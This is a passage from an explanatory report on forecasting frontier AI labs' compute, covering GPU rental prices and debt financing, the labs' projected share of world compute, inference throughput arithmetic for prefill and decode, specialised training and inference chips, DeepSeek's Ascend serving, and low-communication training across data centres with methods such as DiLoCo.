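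SpaceX had been charging small renters more than large ones for scarce chips. Small renters paid $15 to $15.50 an hour for chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. In November SpaceX cut this to between $10 and $12, about what Anthropic and Google already paid. It offered the returned H200s at about $5, below the market rate of $6.53.

Parekh cites several causes for the fall. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which frees those chips for other customers. Owners with short leases also want to find tenants before more chips arrive. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before.

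Demand may be weakening too. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that businesses were using more AI, but their spending was growing much more slowly because cheaper models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had cut the price of tokens. Spending slowed most at the companies that used AI most.

It is too early to call this a glut. A B200 still cost much more to rent in late November than in August, and a few weeks of falling prices could reverse. But the fall shows that a lab can no longer assume somebody will want its spare chips at the price it paid.

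### Is one buyer's gain another's loss?

For the next year or so, the supply of AI chips will be close to fixed, so almost every chip Anthropic gets is one that somebody else loses. TSMC and the HBM makers can increase output only slowly, and a lab that wants its supply to grow faster than the world's total has to take chips from other users. For example, the rules on South-East Asian data centres create no new chips, and American labs gain exactly what Chinese companies lose.

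Even within a year, though, the total that matters is the compute people use, which can grow without new chips. SpaceX called the Colossus deal a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". If some of those GPUs would have stood idle after xAI moved its training, Anthropic gained more compute than xAI lost. Startups that resell their spare servers also increase the amount of compute in use.

The claim becomes much weaker over several years. Anthropic's contracts give Broadcom a reason to order more from TSMC, and orders like these are why TSMC is building four new 3 nm fabs. A competitor that buys chips from one of those fabs in 2028 will benefit from demand that Anthropic helped create in 2026. The benefit is partial because TSMC is wary of overbuilding, and late because none of the fabs opens before 2027. A forecaster can reasonably treat supply as fixed for training runs in 2027 and as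 responsive to demand from 2028 onward.

### Is money the limit?

Labs plan to use far more compute than they can buy with their profits, so a shortage of loans could stop their growth before a shortage of chips from TSMC does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's $50 billion programme with Fluidstack. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace almost $50 billion of debt funding it.

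Most of the debt pays for chips. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this purpose, can borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems, and it must cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion guaranteed by Broadcom and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last.

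Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack rents them and supplies Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Together, the chips and buildings cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the estimate of up to $50 billion by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier labs. But in introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, The Information argued that the main bottleneck was capital, not compute. Both can be right about different borrowers. Anthropic has suppliers that profit from its growth and will guarantee its debts, while a small cloud company may have neither a guarantor nor a well-known tenant.

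Investors have become more cautious since August. In late November Anthropic's shares closed below their IPO price. OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report that McKay cites. This caution matters less for 2027 than for later years, because lenders have already committed money for many of the chips due in 2027. AI XPV Platform, for example, expects to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027.

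Later, money could become the tighter limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require annual investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, even as chips provide more computing power per dollar. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

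### How much could two labs control by 2028?

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew about threefold in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that this continues and that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. Their share would then grow by a factor of 4/3 each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)ⁿ after *n* years and doubling in about 2.4 years.

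The same assumptions also determine how much of each year's new compute the two labs would need:

| Year | Share of all compute at year-end | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year they would need more new compute than the world produced. Their growth would therefore have to slow before then, unless the whole industry sped up.

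Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made a bolder forecast in an August episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Dylan Patel said that about a third of the compute that came online in 2026 was for the two labs and that their share was increasing.

This agrees well with Epoch AI's numbers for 2026. If both labs quadruple their compute during the year, OpenAI will end it with about 7 million H100e and Anthropic with nearly 5 million. If installation takes three months, the chips running worldwide will increase from 16 million to 42 million H100e. The two labs will take 34% of that increase and end the year with 28% of the total.

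The disagreement is about what happens next, and it depends partly on what "by 2028" means. If the world's total computing power grows 2.6-fold in 2027, the two labs' computing power would need to grow 4.7-fold that year for them to have half of the total at the start of 2028. OpenAI's plans fall well short of this. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps 12 GW. If chips keep improving, that would be about 19 million H100e, or 18% of the total. Even if Anthropic matched it, the two labs together would have little more than a third.

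A majority by the end of 2028 is more plausible. The labs would need to grow about 3.4-fold a year for two years, which is slower than OpenAI grew in 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the labs reach half only in early 2029, mainly because it assumes the world's total keeps tripling. If the total grows more slowly, the labs' share rises faster, provided they can still pay.

Dylan Patel thinks they can, because they earn more from each chip than other users do. A megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, a margin that lets a company outbid almost anyone. The cost figure seems right as an annual one, since OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW, or about $13 million per megawatt.

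But Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, according to Parekh. If each megawatt served the same number of tokens, revenue per megawatt would fall from $50 million to about $25 million, still well above the cost of the compute. Another halving would bring revenue down to that cost, and the labs could no longer outbid everyone else. Better chips and software let each megawatt serve more tokens, so revenue per megawatt should fall more slowly than the token price. The best way to decide between the two forecasts is to watch whether revenue per megawatt stays far above rents.

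## Step three: check what each chip is good for

H100-equivalents are a fair guide to how fast a lab's chips can train a model but a poor guide to how many customers they can serve, because serving also depends on memory speed, as the comparison of the H200 with the H100 showed. A chip can therefore be strong at one job and weak at the other, and moving it to the job it is weak at wastes some of what its owner paid for.

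### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and saves each token's intermediate results in memory as the KV cache (for "keys and values"). In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must reread the model's parameters and the KV cache for all the text so far from memory.

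During prefill, the chips read each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast they work. During decode, they use each parameter they read on only one token per customer, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time, waiting for memory. Training on existing text resembles prefill because the chips can process every token of a passage at once.

Operators make decode more efficient by serving customers in batches. The chips then read the parameters once to produce a token for every customer in the batch, but they must still read each customer's KV cache separately.

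Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a simple rule to estimate how long this work takes:

Time = the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes to move ÷ memory speed)

The rule uses the larger number rather than the sum because a chip can do the arithmetic for one part of the model while it fetches the next part.

### The batch size at which the limit changes

Epoch AI applies the rule to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the full set takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can do 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision and read 576 terabytes per second from memory.

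Reading all the parameters once takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or about 0.87 milliseconds (ms). Prefill needs one such reading and decode needs 1,000, which makes 869 ms in total however many customers share the batch. Each customer then adds:

- 1 ms of arithmetic for prefill
- 0.5 ms of arithmetic for decode
- 0.5 ms of reading that customer's KV cache during decode

The rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter per token accounts for most of the prefill time. It gives 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which takes the rack 0.7 ms. The rest of the time goes to attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it.

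Operators can also use arithmetic units that sit idle during decode to start prefill for the next batch. With this overlap, a batch of *B* customers needs 1.5 × *B* ms of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × *B* ms of data movement, and takes whichever is longer. The two times are equal at about 870 customers.

| Customers in the batch | Arithmetic | Data movement | What sets the pace | Output tokens per second |
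|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 ms | 874 ms | Memory | 11,000 |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | Memory | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | Both | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | Arithmetic | 667,000 |

Below 870 customers, adding another barely slows the others. Above 870, adding customers doesn't increase the rack's total token output, so everyone waits longer. With 100 customers, the arithmetic units are busy only 16% of the time, so faster arithmetic would not help. Nvidia's GB300 rack can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 rack but reads memory no faster, so it would serve 100 customers at the same speed and 2,000 customers up to 50% faster.

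So memory limits serving only when batches are small, and operators choose small batches to answer quickly. The crossover also depends on the prompt's length. It falls to 130 customers with 25,000 input tokens, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of that length.

These figures assume perfect hardware. To correct them, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real runs from a public database of tests by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The 30% is low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to each other. The full model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small language model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass. After the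 correction, the estimate for one GB200 rack fell from over 600,000 to about 400,000 output tokens per second.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI compute by FLOP/s. If all of them served Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI estimates, their output would depend heavily on the length of the requests:

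| Input and output tokens per request | World output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The chips are the same in every row, but the output differs by a factor of 40. Nobody can calculate how many customers a lab's chips can serve without knowing what those customers ask for.

Demand is harder to estimate. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, Epoch AI estimates that they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Today's chips could easily supply that for short requests, but perhaps not for the longest ones. Token supply for a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens Google processed and one estimate of the total across all providers were both growing about tenfold. Epoch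 AI concluded in May 2026 that a shortage was probably near, and that tokens from large models would become more expensive.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison between 3.4 and 10 is weaker than it looks. Nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens, and if the tenfold growth came from small models, it needed much less than tenfold growth in compute. Falling prices also encouraged people to use more tokens. Later events only partly fit the forecast. GPU rents rose for most of 2026, but Anthropic's token prices fell by about half in the autumn.

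The estimate for long requests is also probably too low. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so it assumes the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. But a coding agent sends nearly the same text at every step, and an operator can keep the KV cache from the previous step. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found 97.2% of its input tokens already in the cache, so its chips had to process only about one in 36.

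### What H100-equivalents miss

Agents make memory and networking more important. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark called AgentX from 393 real coding sessions, and the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). SemiAnalysis explains that the caches for these long conversations fill up the HBM, so operators have to move some of them to slower memory or disks. Operators also have to send each new request to the chips that hold its cache, or send the cache to other chips.

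Peak FLOP/s doesn't capture any of this. SemiAnalysis measured a B200 generating 941 tokens per second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack where fast links connect 72 B200s. The chip and the model were the same in both tests, as Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) stresses, so the two B200s count the same in H100-equivalents.

How chips compare also depends on numerical precision. H100-equivalents compare chips at 8 bits, where a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. At 4 bits, which the Kimi example uses for the model's parameters, the GB200 runs twice as fast as it does at 8 bits, while the H100 runs no faster because it has no 4-bit hardware.

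Newer chips have improved more at serving agents than at arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

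A forecaster who measures both research and serving in H100-equivalents (H100e) can get the wrong answer for research compute. Suppose a lab has 1 million H100e and uses half for research and half for serving agents. Over the next year, its fleet improves at the same rate as the world's, and its customers want 4.6 times as many tokens.

| | Start (million H100e) | A year later, if serving needs 4.6× the H100e | A year later, using Li's growth rates |
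|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Serving | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Left for research | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The lab's research compute grows 2.6-fold, because the new fleet can serve 4.6 times as many tokens and half of it is still enough for the customers. By the simple count, research compute would shrink by 40%. Using the inference figure for training overstates the growth of training compute by a factor of 1.8.

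Serving capacity therefore needs its own unit. One option is tokens per second for a stated model and request length. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, uses the number of agents per megawatt that a system can run at an acceptable speed. This is useful for labs that report their capacity in gigawatts, but it is a poor guide to how fast they can train models.

### Chips for one job

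Chip designers have begun to build for these differences. In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). Google's fifth generation also came in two versions, though the next two generations largely used a single design, according to Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026).

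According to Google Cloud, the 8t and 8i can both do every stage of AI work, although one is labelled for training and the other for inference. The 8t is designed for very large pre-training jobs, in systems of up to 9,600 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes the 8i as a chip for fast responses and reasoning. Google DeepMind could train on the 8i, but it would get less training for its money.

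Some inference chips are much harder to switch to training. Groq's LPU has no HBM and keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. It can move 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times as much as a B200, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. That makes it very good at decode. But SRAM takes up a lot of space per byte, so an operator has to spread a large model over a great many chips. The LPU is a poor choice for training, which needs several times more memory than inference because the chips must also store the planned changes to each parameter.

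SRAM chips also complicate the supply estimate because a shortage of HBM doesn't limit their production. A lab could use them to increase its serving capacity even when it cannot get more GPUs.

Specialised chips make a lab less flexible. Managers with general-purpose GPUs can decide each month how many to use for training, but if they buy separate chips for training and inference, they make part of that decision when they order, perhaps a year or more before the chips arrive. If customer demand is then lower than expected, the lab can't use all its spare inference chips for a bigger pre-training run.

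### The cost of moving software

A chip whose hardware suits a job can still perform poorly if the software doesn't suit the chip. Most AI software was first developed on Nvidia's GPUs. To run well on another design, it needs new kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip) and often a new way of dividing the model among chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that they may need both before a model reaches the speed the hardware allows.

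This work can greatly increase a chip's output. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per chip in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to a free serving program. Its output rose 19-fold, while its rating in H100-equivalents stayed the same. Wing is an investment firm and probably chose a striking case, but even a much smaller gain would matter more than most differences between chip generations.

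Much of the cost of porting software is paid once and then shared. Google is working with the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many companies use to serve models, and of PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building them. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that the TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 in a test with single requests. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Google's TPU customers. For labs of that size, the engineers who port the software cost little compared with the chips, but a small developer may spend more on them than it would save.

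Serving is usually easier to move than training. A serving program only has to run a finished model on one or a few racks, and an operator can test it on a small part of the traffic. Training software also has to calculate parameter updates and keep thousands of chips synchronized for weeks. Small numerical errors can build up until the run fails.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

American export rules restrict DeepSeek's access to Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a successful run, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

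Serving went better. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software packages, including attention kernels and code for communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes it useful. They also found that Huawei sells Ascend 950 chips that fall short of the full specification, so the chip comes in many variants with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. Two chips with the same name may therefore not be interchangeable.

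On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. The system was already handling a substantial part of DeepSeek's live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens per second for each request.

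Each Ascend chip could process about 26,000 new input tokens per second, or 930,000 when 凤凰网 also counted tokens found in the cache. The larger number depends as much on how repetitive DeepSeek's customers' requests are as on Huawei's chip, so a service with less repetitive requests would have a much lower figure. DeepSeek published no matching figures for Nvidia chips, so its results show that Ascend can serve a popular model quickly but not how many Nvidia chips each one replaces.

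Chips that can only serve models can still increase a lab's training compute by freeing other chips for training. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) cites brokers who expect Chinese developers to serve on Huawei's Ascend chips and use the freed Nvidia chips to improve their models. The brokers have an interest in selling shares, but their reasoning is sound up to a point. If a developer has 100,000 Nvidia chips and uses 60,000 of them for serving, moving all its customers to Huawei chips would raise its training fleet from 40,000 to 100,000. Further Huawei chips would add nothing to training unless training included work that they could do.

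Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. Huawei would need to overcome the problems of 2025 before DeepSeek could rely on it for large training runs too. Fast serving is only indirect evidence that Huawei has done so.

### Rollouts on serving chips

Serving chips can be used for part of training when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and generating them is inference, so a chip that is good at generating answers for customers is also good at this.

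Moving rollouts to serving chips could let a lab do many more model updates. Suppose a lab runs reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips that spend 58% of their time on rollouts, as in one of the workloads that Gholipour and colleagues timed, and 42% on updating the model. If serving chips take over all the rollouts, the original chips can spend all their time on updates and do 2.4 times as many. The serving chips must then also produce 2.4 times as many rollouts, which would take about 138,000 chips of the original type. If rollouts had taken 85% of the time, the original chips could do nearly seven times as many updates, but the lab would need far more serving chips.

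The Kimi example shows how much capacity a lab loses while it waits for the slowest rollouts. No customer is waiting for the results, so the lab can start with large batches that use the chips efficiently. But when only 10 rollouts are left on a GB200 rack, the rack generates about 11,000 tokens per second instead of 667,000, and almost all its arithmetic capacity is idle. A chip with faster memory finishes these last rollouts sooner, even if it has fewer FLOP/s.

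Using separate chips adds work. After each update, or every few updates, the lab has to send the serving chips the new parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes for a model like Kimi K2.6 at 4-bit precision. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the training chips may calculate slightly different probabilities for an attempt than the chips that generated it. The software has to correct for this, or the training can become unstable. Labs have solved such problems on their own clusters, but they don't publish what share of their rollouts runs on chips bought for serving.

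An estimate of a lab's largest training run therefore needs two counts of its chips. The count for pre-training should include only chips that train well, weighted by the utilisation they achieve in training. The count for reinforcement learning can also include serving chips, up to the number needed to generate rollouts as fast as the training chips can learn from them.

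## Step four: check whether chips in different places can train one model

The largest data centres at the end of 2025 each held about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). One of them was Anthropic's site at New Carlisle. Anthropic could use about 1.19 million H100e in total, so its largest site held about a quarter of its compute. If a training run has to fit on one site, the other three quarters can't contribute to it.

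### What the chips exchange

Distance matters most in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually spread pre-training over several sites by dividing up the text. Every site holds a full copy of the model, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Each site processes its share of a batch of text.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter to predict the text better.
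3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy and starts on the next batch.

In data parallelism, each site trains a copy of the same model on different data, and the sites combine their gradients after each batch. No site can start the next batch until the slowest one has sent its gradient, so one slow link leaves all the other chips idle.

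Chips within a site exchange much more data than this. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers also divide each copy among many chips, which pass intermediate results to each other throughout the step. Engineers keep that traffic inside the site, so each site has to be large enough to train a whole copy of the model.

Long links add delay in two ways. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km of optical fibre. A link can also carry only so many bits per second, and high capacity costs more over a long distance than within a building. For large models, limited capacity usually causes far more delay than the speed of light.

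### A model with a trillion parameters

At two bytes per parameter, a gradient for a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it one way over a 10-terabit-per-second link takes 1.6 seconds. Two sites can send each other their gradients at the same time, because the link carries traffic in both directions.

Whether 1.6 seconds is a long time depends on the length of a training step, which is the length of the run divided by the number of updates. The table uses two training schedules from Epoch AI and assumes that each run lasts 100 days and the chips do nothing while they wait.

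| Schedule | Updates | Length of a step | Time added by the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion tokens) | 235,000 | 37 seconds | 4% |
| A hypothetical 10 GW run (2,000 trillion tokens) | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds | 33% |

Larger runs leave less time per step because batches can't grow as fast as the training data. Beyond a certain batch size, adding text barely improves the gradient, and that threshold grows only as roughly the square root of the amount of data.

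The 10 GW run comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which examines whether 23 sites in the eastern United States could train one model. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect the sites. With links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, the sites could exchange gradients in about 220 milliseconds, adding less than 5% to the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

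Links this fast already exist. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity between a pair of its data centre regions at 16 to 48 petabits per second. At the lower speed, sending the trillion-parameter gradient would take one millisecond.

A developer with slower links can also shrink or hide the delay:

- **Overlap.** The software can send the gradient for the model's last layers while the chips are still calculating the rest.
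- **Rounding.** With 4 bits per number instead of 16, the 1.6 seconds become 0.4.
- **Sending only the largest changes.** Each site saves up the small ones and adds them to later updates.
- **Exchanging less often.** Each site trains alone for many steps between exchanges.

In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) trained small models through a simulated fibre link to measure how much rounding raises their error. Sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a 1,000 km link could carry and raised the model's final error by about 0.4%. Sending 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. In longer runs the 4-bit errors accumulated because the copies at different sites drifted away from the central one, and the increase in final error reached 86%. This increase disappeared once the central copy used the same rounded update as the sites. The model in these tests had only 22,000 parameters,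 so the percentages may not apply to large models, but any developer who rounds updates has to prevent the drift.

### Training across campuses so far

The best published efficiency figures come from a single campus. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, joined by fibre so that they work as one machine. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster did useful work more than 85% of the time when Meta pre-trained its Muse Wonder models, and more than 90% of the time during their reinforcement learning.

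Much of the lost time comes from faults, since one bad server can stop the whole job. Meta recorded an interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes, and a job on a million GPUs about every 3 minutes. Very large runs would therefore lose time even if distance caused no delay.

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings using data parallelism. Epoch AI suspects Google used two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on its New Albany campus. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* argues that Google could connect its Ohio clusters to those in Iowa and Nebraska, which would make several gigawatts available to train one model.

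Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta is the most ambitious announced so far. The two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel between them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre. Neither that article nor Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the engineering, gives the link's data rate or the share of training time lost to it.

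The distance is surprising because Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, had earlier suggested that linked sites would need to be relatively close together (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*). Microsoft chose distant sites because it could get land and power there. It lists OpenAI among the network's users, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has trained a released model across both sites.

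Nvidia has tested a similar distance. In May 2025 it trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. At two bytes per parameter, the model's gradient is a third the size of the one in the example.

### Methods that synchronise rarely

Without a very fast link, a developer can use DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

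1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
4. A coordinator averages these movements over all the sites.
5. It applies the average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds, so that the model keeps moving in directions that the rounds agree on.
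6. The sites receive the new model and start the next round.

If a site's parameters were θ at the start of a round and θₘ at the end, its movement is θ − θₘ. The coordinator averages these movements across sites and treats the result as an ordinary gradient. The sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step. In the trillion-parameter example with 4.8-second steps, setting *H* to 100 means one 1.6-second exchange every eight minutes, so the time lost to communication falls from 33% to 0.3%. With a link ten times slower, the loss would still be only about 3%.

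The drawback is that the sites' copies of the model diverge during a round, and averaging their separate changes doesn't work as well as synchronizing them at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as a trade-off for less communication.

Two later versions of DiLoCo fix other weaknesses. The original sends the whole model at once, so it still needs a fast link for a short time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. But fast sites still have to wait for slow ones, and a failure at one site can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to wait for every site. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and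 gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.

In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that continues with fewer chips after a failure. But the simulation assumes each chip fails once a year, and Meta's GPUs ran more than five times as long between interruptions. At Meta's rate, the simulation implies roughly 97% and 84%, a much smaller but still useful gain.

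Google also used the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

These are some of the largest runs with infrequent or compressed communication:

| Run | Parameters | Where it ran |
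|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Over the internet |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four US regions |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Over the internet |
| Covenant72B (under way in December 2025) | 72 billion | Over the internet |
| DiLoCoX, described by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418* | 107 billion | Clusters with slow links |

### How much quality is lost?

In Google's tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo performed almost as well as conventionally trained models, averaging 64.1% on a set of benchmarks compared with 64.4%. Douillard and colleagues got similar results when they used eight groups of chips to train models of up to 9 billion parameters.

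Epoch AI gives a less favourable figure for the original DiLoCo. Using scaling experiments by Charles and colleagues, it finds that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect on the model as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

The newer method may be better, but both findings could also be true, because a model trained with a third less compute scores only slightly lower on most benchmarks, and scores in Google's tests varied by several tenths of a point between runs. A forecaster estimating how much compute the method wastes should therefore give more weight to the 1.5 figure.

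Neither figure comes from a model of frontier size. One of Google's main tests trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is more than 10,000 times that. Google found that its method compared better with conventional training as models grew, which is encouraging, but applying that trend to frontier models requires a large extrapolation.

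### Training over the internet

All of these methods could in principle let people train a model on computers scattered around the world. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company training a model across several of its own clusters, because a community that trains over the internet may have no central point of control.

In December 2025 Epoch AI studied how far such training could scale. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if computers exchanged full gradients at every step over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. INTELLECT-1 communicated far less because it used DiLoCo to synchronise only once every 100 steps and sent its updates as 8-bit numbers. It synchronised for 7 minutes after about every 38 minutes of training, or 16% of the total time. Epoch AI concludes that better compression and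 communicating during computation could allow much larger runs, and that bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit soon.

Loss of quality is a bigger problem. If every eightfold increase in participants multiplies the compute needed to reach the same quality by 1.5, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. Epoch AI offers this as a naive extrapolation, since nobody has measured DiLoCo at that scale.

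The hardest part is getting enough chips. The largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. They were growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and uses two earlier projects to judge how large a network could get:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is similar to GPT-4.
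- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous to decentralised training. It assumes that $30 billion buys about a gigawatt, but Anthropic's programme with Fluidstack costs about $45 billion per gigawatt. Owners of good AI chips can also rent them out for several dollars an hour, so an internet project would have to pay about as much. Epoch AI expects decentralised runs to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, and frontier companies to keep using data centres, which are more efficient. A forecast of a frontier lab's compute can therefore leave out decentralised networks.

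### Which jobs tolerate distance?

The jobs in this table run from the most tolerant of distance to the least:

| Job | Chips that must be close together | What passes between sites | How often |
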